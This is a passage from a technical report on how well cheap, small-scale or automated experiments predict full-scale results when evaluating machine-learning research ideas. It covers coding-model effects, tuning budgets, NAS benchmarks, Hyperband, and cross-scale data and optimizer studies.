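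A judge trained on the paper scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas, a preference the outcomes do not support. All the ideas were about prompting, and the agent used a model that is now old, so the result may not hold for other kinds of research or for current models. At the study's rates of pay, each outcome also cost about $2,900 in wages, bonuses and reviews, not counting computing.

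### Changing the coder

With automatic coding, testing an idea takes only a few GPU-hours, but the result depends on the coding model. In the automated research system of Si and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 50 ideas for each of two tasks. One task was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for training a small model in mathematics. Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5 as the coder on this task halved the share of ideas that gave a valid result, from 84% to 42%. On the second task, pretraining a small language model, the share fell from 90% to 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The swap does not show whether Sonnet was better at programming in general or only at interpreting its own descriptions.

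Because failed runs earn zero, an idea that runs with probability q and earns a reward of r when it does has an expected reward of

q × r

On the GRPO task, the reward is the trained model's accuracy. If a change that has no effect runs 90% of the time and gets the baseline's 48.0%, its expected reward is 0.432. An idea as good as the best one in the researchers' search, at 69.4%, would have an expected reward of only 0.347 if it ran half the time. It would have to run about 62% of the time to match the change that has no effect.

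The pretraining task leaves even less room for failed runs. The best recipe from the search earned 0.318 and the baseline earned 0.307, so an equally good idea must run more than 96% of the time to match a useless change that always runs. The reward then mainly measures how easily a particular model can code the idea.

Most coding failures involved complicated changes or software packages that the system did not support. Leaving failed runs out of the training data would avoid the false zeros but would also leave a judge with few examples of complicated ideas. It is better to record separately whether the code ran and, if it did, what it scored. A better coder can then retry the failures.

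### Tuning budgets and repeated implementations

The usual remedy for unequal tuning is to search equally hard for good settings of both methods:

1. List the settings of each method and the range to search.
2. Fix the search procedure and the number of trials in advance.
3. Choose the best settings on validation data.
4. Rerun the chosen versions with fresh seeds and compare them on test data.

*Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) used the same automatic tuner for an ordinary LSTM and a new variant with two extra settings. Even with the same number of trials, such a comparison isn't perfectly equal, because two extra settings with, say, five possible values each make the full grid 25 times larger.

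The winner can also depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each possible tuning budget. This needs no extra runs, because it reuses the trials from the search. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator was biased and derived an unbiased one, which averages the best score over every possible set of k trials. If v₁ to vₙ are the scores of n random trials, sorted from worst to best, the expected best of k trials is

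Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

For example, suppose five trials of an old method score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and five trials of a new one score 60, 64, 70, 75 and 78. With a budget of one trial, the old method is better on average, by 72.0 to 69.4. With a budget of two, the new method is better, because its expected best score is 74.1 and the old method's is 73.0. The original estimator can count the same trial twice, which lowers the new method's figure to 73.2. The right label for this pair therefore depends on the budget, as Dodge and colleagues also found in their case studies, and a judge needs to know the budget to make a sensible prediction.

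Tuning doesn't fix bugs, so some ideas need a second implementation. Suppose the effect of coding has a standard deviation of c across implementations. If m independent implementations each have n runs, the reliability ratio is

s² / (s² + c²/m + e²/(mn))

where s and e are the standard deviations of the true effects and of the seed noise, as before. If s, c and e are equal, ten runs of one implementation give a ratio of 0.48. Two runs of each of five implementations give 0.77 with the same number of runs.

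This assumes that coding errors are independent and average to zero. Bugs probably make ideas look worse more often than better. One coding model may also repeat its mistakes, so it helps to use different coders. Si and colleagues' system drafts ten versions but runs only one, so it gets none of this benefit.

### A fixed coder

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model and human expert the same coding agent. The model or person proposing experiments (the "Researcher") never sees the code. The coding agent (the "Coder"), always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments without knowing whether a person or a model described them. It reports the results but may not interpret them or suggest next steps. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another checks the reports for research advice and test scores. If a description is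 missing something important, the Coder explains what, and the Researcher can resubmit it, so an idea need not fail because its first description was vague.

Separating the roles could hold a model back, because the Researcher cannot inspect the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent, six times on each of the eight tasks. They measured its compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. The multiplier was 0.84 with separate roles and 0.80 for the single agent, a ratio of 1.05 with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67. The split had no detectable effect, but the experiment can't rule out a fairly large one in either direction.

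The comparison is also limited because the single agent used maximum reasoning effort while the Coder used a lower setting. Opus 4.8 filled both roles, so the comparison would not detect any problems that arise when one model implements another's ideas, as GPT-5 did with Sonnet's.

A fixed coder makes researchers easier to compare, but it can still distort the scores of individual ideas. If Opus 4.8 codes an idea badly, the idea will score badly no matter who proposes it. GPT-5 was also a fixed coder, and more than half of Sonnet's GRPO ideas failed when GPT-5 implemented them. A good coder can also implement the same description correctly in several ways that give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn mention this source of noise but did not measure it.

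### Should difficulty count against an idea?

One could reasonably object that an idea really is worth less if it is hard to implement or tune. Lucic and colleagues accepted that their method favored GANs with fewer settings and considered this fair, because practitioners face the same search. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) found that adding a gradient penalty, an extra term that steadies training, sometimes improved the images, but that having to tune one more setting made it less efficient for a given budget.

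This argument is convincing when every user has to retune the method, but much weaker when one group can tune it once and share the result. Suppose an idea would save 5% of a training run that takes a million GPU-hours, which is 50,000 GPU-hours. On the small pretraining task, 2,000 failed attempts at about 3.3 GPU-hours each would use about 6,700. Even a very awkward idea could be worth the trouble if the gain holds at the larger scale.

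Difficulty also depends on the coding model, as the swap between Sonnet and GPT-5 showed. If a reward mixes difficulty with quality, a judge trained on it may keep rejecting ideas that newer coding models could implement easily. If a dataset lists the gain, the tuning budget and the completion rate separately, each laboratory can decide how much weight to give difficulty.

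## Benchmark tables of cheap and full evaluations

Retuning and re-implementing every idea makes each outcome more work to obtain, so researchers usually screen ideas with a cheap evaluation first. This works only if the evaluation ranks ideas roughly as full experiments would. Researchers have measured how often it does in two fields, hyperparameter search, which looks for good training settings, and neural architecture search (NAS), which looks for good network designs. They have published tables of thousands of candidates evaluated both ways.

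### Kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how close a reduced evaluation is to the full one. The usual way to lower it is to train for fewer epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers also train on part of the data, shrink the images or use a smaller network. These changes can save less time than expected. When Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) cut 117 datasets to an eighth of their size in *Hyperband*, training became at least three times faster on only 21 of them.

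Some methods score candidates without training each one. Weight sharing trains one large network that contains every candidate, then scores each candidate with the shared parameters. Training-free methods score a network while it still has its random initial parameters.

### How the tables were built

For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design in a small space of image classifiers. Each network repeats one building block, called a cell, with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Each inner node is either a convolution (a filter that slides across the image) in one of two sizes, or pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighboring values. This gives about 423,000 distinct cells. The team trained each one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, with three runs at each length. This produced over 5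 million trained models and took more than 100 years of computing time on TPU chips.

In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) used a smaller space of 15,625 cells, in which each of six connections has one of five operations. They trained every cell for 200 epochs on three image datasets and recorded its accuracy after each epoch. They also did separate 12-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. About half of the cells had three runs with different seeds, and 6,219 had only one.

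LCBench varies training settings as well as network design. In *Auto-Pytorch*, Zimmer, Lindauer and Hutter (2020) drew 2,000 random combinations of seven settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, for small networks that classify tabular data. They trained a network with each combination on 35 datasets for 12, 25 and 50 epochs, using three seeds. These 630,000 runs took 1,500 CPU-hours, or about nine seconds each.

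### How well short runs rank candidates

The table below gives the correlation between short and full runs. The NAS-Bench-201 figures are for validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dong and Yang do not say which type of correlation they used. The LCBench figures are Spearman correlations averaged over datasets. The last column is an estimate for the best tenth of candidates, calculated with a formula explained below.

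| Cheap evaluation | Share of full epochs | All candidates | Best tenth (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, complete 12-epoch run | 6% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| NAS-Bench-201, first 12 of 200 epochs | 6% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| NAS-Bench-201, first 100 of 200 | 50% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| NAS-Bench-201, first 150 of 200 | 75% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| NAS-Bench-201, first 175 of 200 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| LCBench, 12 epochs against 50 | 24% | 0.88 | 0.61 |
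| LCBench, 25 epochs against 50 | 50% | 0.94 | 0.75 |

A complete 12-epoch run predicts the final result better than the accuracy halfway through the full run does, even though reaching that halfway point takes eight times as long. The learning rate explains most of this difference. All of these runs lower it gradually to zero, and most of the improvement in the ranking comes near the end. Ying and colleagues point out that accuracy is noisy in the middle of a long run because the rate is still high, so they trained separate runs of each length.

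On LCBench, Zimmer and colleagues found that, at the larger budgets, shortened schedules ranked candidates a little less accurately than checkpoints from the full schedule. It seems safest to try both methods on a sample of candidates before screening thousands.

The correlations also depend on what the candidates have in common. Zimmer and colleagues repeated the analysis in a larger space with two optimizers, deeper networks and more ways to prevent overfitting, and found quite low correlations on some datasets. They suggest that the best values of some added settings depend on training length. Even so, on all eight test datasets, a search that used short runs did at least as well as one that used only full runs. A search can benefit from a mediocre ranking because it mainly needs to discard bad candidates early, but a judge that learns from the ranking itself needs a more accurate one.

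### Rankings among the best candidates

Correlations over a whole table include many easy comparisons between good and terrible candidates. Among the best candidates, the true differences are smaller but the errors of a short run are about as large as before, so the reliability ratio falls. If short and full results are bell-shaped with correlation ρ, and the variance of full results within the selected group is u² times the variance in the whole table, the correlation within the group is

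ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the best tenth, u² is about 0.17, which lowers a correlation of 0.91 to 0.67. For the best hundredth, it is about 0.10, and the correlation falls to 0.57.

The real drop may be larger, because the results in these tables are skewed rather than bell-shaped. Most designs in NAS-Bench-101 have an accuracy above 90% and the best reaches 94.3%, so the good designs differ by only a few percentage points, while the failures are spread out below them. Dong and Yang found that the correlation between validation and test accuracy fell sharply when they kept only the top designs. Both of those accuracies came from fully trained networks, but the same narrowing of the range would affect short runs. Even full evaluations cannot reliably rank the very best designs, since 11 others in NAS-Bench-101 are within two standard errors of the winner.

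The lower correlations matter more for research judgment because experts already rule out most of the terrible candidates. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors* compares 31 ways to predict a network's accuracy. For this reason, it tests some of them on variations of the best designs as well as on random designs.

NAS-Bench-201 also contains a rough comparison with human expertise. ResNet, a well-known hand-made design, has a test accuracy of 93.97% on CIFAR-10. An evolutionary search guided by 12-epoch runs averaged 93.92% over 500 searches, so it was no better than using ResNet. On the two other datasets, the designs it found beat ResNet by 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points. The short runs therefore added something to what experts already knew, but much less than a comparison with random designs would suggest.

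### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving is the standard way to search with cheap evaluations:

1. Train every candidate for a short time.
2. Discard the worst and keep a fixed share.
3. Train the remaining candidates for longer.
4. Repeat until one is left.

The original method keeps half of the candidates in each round. Hyperband, which builds on it, keeps a third by default. Starting with 81 candidates and a maximum of 81 epochs gives these rounds:

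| Round | Candidates | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search takes 405 epochs, about a sixteenth of the 6,561 needed to train all 81 candidates fully. It would take 297 if each survivor continued from where it stopped. But a run that continues cannot have finished its learning-rate schedule in the earlier round, so this version may rank candidates less accurately.

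It is hard to choose how long the first round should be. Li and colleagues show that a short run is certain to separate two candidates only once each candidate's loss differs from its final value by no more than half the gap between the two final losses. The first round must therefore be longer when the candidates are similar or train slowly, and researchers usually don't know in advance whether they are or do.

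Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times, varying the number of candidates and how long each is first trained. In the same example, the five runs start with 81 candidates for 1 epoch each, 27 for 3, 9 for 9, 6 for 27, and 5 for the full 81. Together they use 1,701 epochs on 128 candidates, about a sixth of what training all 128 in full would take.

On three image datasets, Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than a random search with full runs. On two of them, repeating only Hyperband's most aggressive version, which starts with the equivalent of one epoch of training, worked even better. On the third, Hyperband did worse than a method that extrapolates each learning curve (the score as training proceeds) and stops the runs it predicts will end badly. Extrapolation depends on regularly shaped curves, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning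 curves, describes them as less well-behaved than researchers had thought.

### When learning curves cross

A candidate can be behind in every early comparison and still end up the best. Suppose a fast starter has a loss of 0.20 + 0.30/t after t epochs, and a slow starter has a loss of 0.10 + 0.60/√t.

| Epochs | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.446 |
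| 9 | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| 27 | 0.211 | 0.215 |
| 81 | 0.204 | 0.167 |

If at least 27 of the 81 candidates resemble the fast starter, successive halving discards the slow starter after one epoch. Using more seeds would only make this mistake more consistent. Hyperband's five full runs would find a slow starter among those five candidates, but if one candidate in 100 is a slow starter, the chance that the five include one is about 5%.

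*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains why this happens with learning rates. Some combinations of parameters affect the loss strongly (steep directions) and others affect it weakly (flat directions). Each training step uses only a sample of the data, which makes the parameters jitter in the steep directions. A low learning rate reduces the jitter and improves the loss almost immediately, but it slows progress in the flat directions, which provide much of the long-run improvement.

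A small calculation with their model shows the reversal. Suppose one direction is steep, with curvature 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, and another is flat, with curvature 0.01 and no noise. The steep parameter starts at its best value and the flat one starts 10 units away. Each step with learning rate α multiplies the average distance from the best value in a direction of curvature h by 1 − αh. After 20 steps, the excess loss is 0.50 with a rate of 0.05 and 0.58 with a rate of 0.5. After 500 steps, it is 0.32 with the lower rate and 0.17 with the higher one. Nearly all of the higher rate's remaining loss comes from noise in the steep direction, so lowering the rate at the end would remove most of it.

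Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that reads handwritten digits. They chose learning-rate schedules to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then trained with each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedules chosen on short runs generally led at first but were later overtaken. The schedule chosen at 100 steps ended with a training loss over 1,000 times that of the one chosen at 20,000, although the gap in errors was smaller. In their simulations, adding 50 steps with a falling learning rate before measuring the loss shifted the choice toward higher learning rates. This may partly explain why complete short schedules did so well in NAS-Bench-201.

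The bias disappears in their model if the steps have no noise or if all directions are equally steep, so it matters more for ideas that change the learning rate, batch size or optimizer than for ideas that change, say, the data. A judge trained on short runs could learn a general preference for cautious training settings. Labeling every candidate that a search discards as a bad idea would also be a mistake, because the discarded candidates have short-run scores and the winners have long-run scores. A training set therefore needs to include the length of each run.

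### Scores from shared or untrained networks

Weight sharing can produce good rankings, but small implementation details can ruin them. Dong and Yang measured the correlation between accuracy under shared parameters and accuracy after separate training. For a method called SETN, the correlation was 0.90 when the network's normalization layers, which rescale the signals between operations, used statistics from the current batch of images, and 0.09 when they used averages stored during training. For another method, DARTS, it was below 0.04 either way. DARTS chose designs with a test accuracy of 54.3%, compared with 93.7% for random search with short runs. Dong and Yang suspect that DARTS did badly partly because its settings came from a different search space.

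Parameter count and operation count are the natural baselines for training-free scores because they also require no training. Accuracy generally rises with parameter count in NAS-Bench-101. Replacing a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution, which has a ninth as many parameters, lowers accuracy by an average of 1.16 percentage points. A score that is higher for bigger networks would therefore appear to predict quality, but to be useful to a judge, it has to predict which of two networks of similar size is better. Size alone isn't sufficient, since the best cell in NAS-Bench-101 was not the one that took the most computation to train.

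### Training an agent on cheap configurations

*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) used tables like these to train a language model agent to choose settings for expensive experiments. The tables cover language model design, pretraining settings, reinforcement learning settings and the mixture of data for finetuning. The recorded results represent more than a million GPU-hours, of which Guo and colleagues ran about 4,000 themselves. The agent proposes up to five configurations and receives each result from the table within seconds.

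The agent was trained on cheaper experiments than it was tested on. For pretraining settings, the training runs had 2 to 8 billion tokens and the test runs had 20 to 100 billion. The agent first imitated successful searches, then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the quality of all its proposals. Guo and colleagues measure regret, which is 0 if the agent finds the best configuration and 1 if it finds only the worst. Training lowered the average regret of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.247 to 0.035. Larger untrained models, including GPT-5, had regrets above 0.25 on two of the four problems.

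This is fairly strong evidence that the outcomes of cheap evaluations can teach something useful about expensive runs that a general-purpose model does not already apply. A small number of outcomes may be enough. For reinforcement learning settings, the training data came from four experiments with 18 possible combinations each, or at most 72 different outcomes. However, with only 18 combinations, five random choices would include the best one 28% of the time.

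The agent's reasoning shows that, for pretraining, it learned to lower the learning rate for larger models and raise it slightly for more data. This rule describes how a setting changes with scale, which is what a judge should learn from low-compute runs. For model design, the agent learned to balance size against accuracy, and in one example it picked the middle of three widths in both training and testing. That rule could work just because the good options in both tables were in the middle.

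Guo and colleagues also trained on experiments whose best configuration was the worst one at test time. The agent did worse, though not as badly as an older method, whose regret reached about 0.43. Adding experiments that were less misleading quickly improved the agent's results. Results from low-compute evaluations seem to transfer best when they cover several scales, so that the agent can detect which way the best settings move as scale changes.

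### Candidates outside the tables

Every candidate in these tables comes from a list written in advance, but research often consists of adding an option that was not on the list. A new optimizer like Muon, for example, would not fit in either NAS table, since each uses one optimizer for all its networks. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) still uses both NAS tables to test search methods. *NATS-Bench* (2020) added networks of different sizes, but its search space is also fixed.

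The tables also leave out much of the error in ordinary research. A program generates all the candidates from the same tested parts, so there are no misunderstood proposals and few bugs. Both NAS tables use one training recipe for every design, which leaves out differences in tuning effort. The "full" evaluation is also a small experiment, such as 108 epochs on CIFAR-10, so a high correlation with it is weak evidence that language-model proxy runs predict their much larger targets. For these reasons, low-compute runs probably rank research ideas less accurately than they rank the candidates in these tables.

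A narrow search space also makes learning easier. In LCBench, only 22 of the 2,000 configurations were the best on at least one of the 35 datasets. A well-chosen list of ten came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy on average, although Zimmer and colleagues chose and tested the list on the same datasets. A judge could do well on LCBench by memorizing a few good configurations, but judging research ideas requires evaluating proposals that no table contains.

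## Cross-scale training experiments

Several groups have tested how well small language-model runs predict larger ones by training models with the same set of choices at several sizes and comparing how the choices ranked at each size. Most compared training data and stopped at about a billion parameters.

### Choosing training data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering text, at 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Training three seeds for each combination produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 H100 hours, even though the team stopped most of the repeat runs early. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether results from smaller models predicted which recipe had the better average score at 1 billion parameters.

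Results from models with 150 million parameters, which used about a fiftieth of the compute of the large runs, gave the correct choice for about 80% of pairs. A judge trained on these labels for all 300 pairs would therefore learn from about 60 wrong ones. If the results follow a bell curve, this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between small and large runs. Squaring that correlation gives a reliability ratio of about 0.65, which reflects seed noise and scale mismatch together.

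Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model much smaller than the target did better than chance. When Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it answered correctly, prediction accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

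Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found closer agreement in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets and measured the loss on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much compute. On two benchmarks this held even when the small models answered no better than random guessing. For the 40-million-parameter models, which used 1/370 of the largest models' compute, the agreement was weak on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA but still high on the other four test sets.

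Some of those ten training sets, such as Wikipedia alone, were very different from the others, which made them easier to rank and raised the correlation. Khaddaj and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which proxies of various sizes picked the training examples for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. Choosing individual examples seems to require a proxy much closer in scale to the large model than ranking whole collections does.

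Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that a company would tune its large model for whichever data it chose, so small runs should predict each recipe's result after tuning. They compared 23 recipes on this basis, which took more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the recipes' results on proxy models of 70 to 125 million parameters and on a tuned larger model was below 0.75. When they lowered the proxies' learning rate below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. A team that picked its data with the standard proxies could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

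Their explanation starts from a single training step. A step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by approximately

−aη + cη²/2

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text and c measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. With η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0079. With η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07, so the order reverses. At very low rates only a matters, and Wang and colleagues found that rankings based on it changed little with model size.

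They also proved that low learning rates preserve the ranking in sufficiently wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, but the proof is only suggestive for language models. The low-rate score mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, so a judge trained on it would probably learn to prefer data that resembles the validation set. The method also can't test ideas that change the learning rate itself. For comparing data, however, it is an easy fix, with good evidence that it works up to 1 billion parameters.

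### Rankings that reverse with model size

Some choices rank differently at different model sizes because larger models really do work best with different settings. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of scarce text with ordinary web text and varied the number of passes through the scarce text. The scarce text always made up 80% of the training tokens, so more passes also meant a longer run.

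On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but a loss 0.139 higher at 80 million. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but a loss 0.104 higher at 80 million. Wang and Kanamori then compared 8 and 16 passes at 520 million parameters in two separate experiments with six seeds each. Eight passes used half the training tokens and gave a lower loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of about 0.52, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

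Their formula shows why better small-scale measurements would not have revealed the reversal. Suppose option b beats option a by m in the small model, and moving to the large model changes their losses by δ(b) and δ(a). The advantage of a in the large model is then

δ(b) − δ(a) − m

Repeating the small runs improves the estimate of m but gives no information about the two changes. On two other collections, medical papers and court decisions, mistakenly reusing the number of passes that was best at 80 million parameters raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 and 2.49, respectively.

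The evidence on optimizers is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues measured speedups that fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also fitted curves to 16 runs of AdamW and Muon, which predict that Muon would be slightly worse at 7 billion. Even at 1.2 billion, Muon's lower loss no longer gave better benchmark results (an average of 67.0%, against 67.2% for AdamW). However, Qiu and colleagues mention that developers have successfully trained trillion-parameter models with Muon. Those runs had no AdamW counterpart to measure a speedup against, but they are a reason to doubt that Muon generally falls behind at 7 billion.

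Scale includes the amount of training data as well as model size. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer with up to four times the standard amount of data per parameter, but the optimizers SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. They also found that rankings could flip during a run as the learning rate fell, so they advise comparing only finished runs. Magnusson and colleagues, by contrast, found that for comparing training data, unfinished runs were as good as finished ones that used the same compute. The difference makes sense if changing the data interacts less with the learning-rate schedule than changing the optimizer does.

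Gains can also grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure an improvement by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023.

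Another gain came from correcting an influential early rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The rule recommended too little data for large models, partly because it was based on small experiments. Within the range of those experiments, it did about as well as the later "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the same 2023 budget, the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

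Most of the other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word positions, each reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together these changes gave about the same gain at every size, so researchers could have judged them correctly from small runs. Small runs can still lead researchers to overestimate the combined gain from several changes. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

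These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the largest figures are sensitive to the fitted curves. The evidence that small runs hide large gains therefore depends partly on extrapolating from small runs. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 doesn't rely on extrapolation and is enough to show that a gain can depend strongly on scale.

### Proxies for reasoning

A small model may be unable to do the target task at all. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked models' accuracy during training on MATH500, a test set of competition-style mathematics problems. Larger models improved steadily, but the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and drifted downward. A judge trained with that accuracy as its reward would learn almost nothing, or would learn that more training lowers accuracy.

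Koh and colleagues replace accuracy with a smoother score called rBridge:

1. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem.
2. The small model reads the reasoning and predicts each token, which gives a loss per token.
3. Tokens of which the frontier model was confident get more weight, so that numbering and stylistic choices matter less.

With proxy models of up to 98 million parameters, the score picked the better of two DataDecide recipes 80.8% of the time. The other scores tested needed at least 100 times as much compute to do as well. The score also predicted the accuracy of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

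Neither result quite shows that researchers can use small models to choose between ideas for improving reasoning. The recipe test used general science and commonsense questions because the harder benchmarks were too noisy even at the 1.2-billion-parameter target. The tests at 13 and 32 billion parameters varied the amount of training on one dataset. Since more training helps both small and large models, any smooth measure of progress would correlate with the target to some extent. Koh and colleagues did apply a fitted curve to a second dataset at 7 billion parameters, with low error, but one additional dataset is a limited test.

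### What a judge learns from small runs alone

Suppose idea A lowers the loss by 0.05 at 10¹⁸ operations and its gain halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Idea B lowers the loss by 0.01 at every scale. After x tenfold increases, A's gain is 0.05/2ˣ, which equals 0.01 when x is about 2.3. B therefore gives the larger gain above about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from A | Gain from B |
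|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.0500 | 0.0100 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.0250 | 0.0100 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.0125 | 0.0100 |
| 10²¹ | 0.0063 | 0.0100 |
| 10²² | 0.0031 | 0.0100 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |

Suppose a judge learns only from runs at 10¹⁸ operations, and that single runs are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A looks better 76% of the time when comparing one run of each idea, 92% of the time when comparing averages of four runs, and 99.8% of the time with averages of 16. If the target is 10²² operations, A is the wrong answer, so extra runs make the judge more likely to choose wrongly. If the noise were only 0.004, as in the optimizer comparisons at 125 million parameters, one run of each idea would give the wrong answer almost every time.

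Training on more ideas doesn't help either, if all the outcomes come from small experiments. The judge gets better at predicting which ideas work at 10¹⁸ operations, and its accuracy on held-out small experiments goes up, so that test wouldn't reveal the problem. An experienced researcher who knew that gains like A's usually fade would pick B before seeing any results. The judge could do worse than this researcher, however many small-scale outcomes it trains on.

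The experiments above suggest that a judge trained on small runs would recommend too many passes over scarce data, and data recipes that happen to suit the proxy's learning rate. If Wen and colleagues are right, it would also overrate optimizers whose speedups shrink as models grow. It would underrate anything that improves an ability small models lack, as well as architectures like the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM increased with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some algorithms may even do harm at small scales and help at large ones. The judge would learn to reject those outright.

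### The distance to frontier models

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification on social media. The largest models may be among the exceptions, so 10²⁶ is a reasonable round number for a frontier run but not a ceiling.

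The table compares this with the largest runs in several experiments. Its figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, with two exceptions. The DataDecide total is the one Magnusson and colleagues report, and the AutoScientists figure is based on the assumption that the GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed.

| Experiment | Largest runs (operations) | Factor below 10²⁶ |
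|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists, five minutes on one H100 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | about 800 million |
| Wang and Kanamori, 520 million parameters | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 million |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, 760 million | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million |
| Wang and colleagues, 1 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 800,000 |
| DataDecide, 1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 140,000 |
| Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 70,000 |
| Koh and colleagues, 32 billion | 7 × 10²³ | 140 |

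Koh and colleagues come much closer to the frontier than the rest, but they did not use their largest models to compare different ideas. In the other experiments, the gap between the largest run and the frontier is far wider than 50-fold, where DataDecide's proxies ranked 80% of pairs correctly, or 175-fold, where Khaddaj and colleagues found close agreement. Nobody has published a comparable test across a factor of 100,000 that ends at the frontier.

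Small pretraining runs use less compute than full-scale training, and they also leave out the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A small pretraining run therefore gives no direct evidence about how an idea affects reinforcement learning.

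### Settings that transfer across width

One remedy is to adjust the training settings for model size by a rule, so that settings that suit a small model can be converted to suit a large one. Each output of a wider layer sums more terms, so the same learning rate can change the output more. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, adjusts initialization and learning rates so that each layer's output changes by about the same amount per step at any width. For Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, the learning rate halves when the width doubles. For Muon, the right rate depends only on the ratio of a layer's output width to its input width, so it stays the same when both double.

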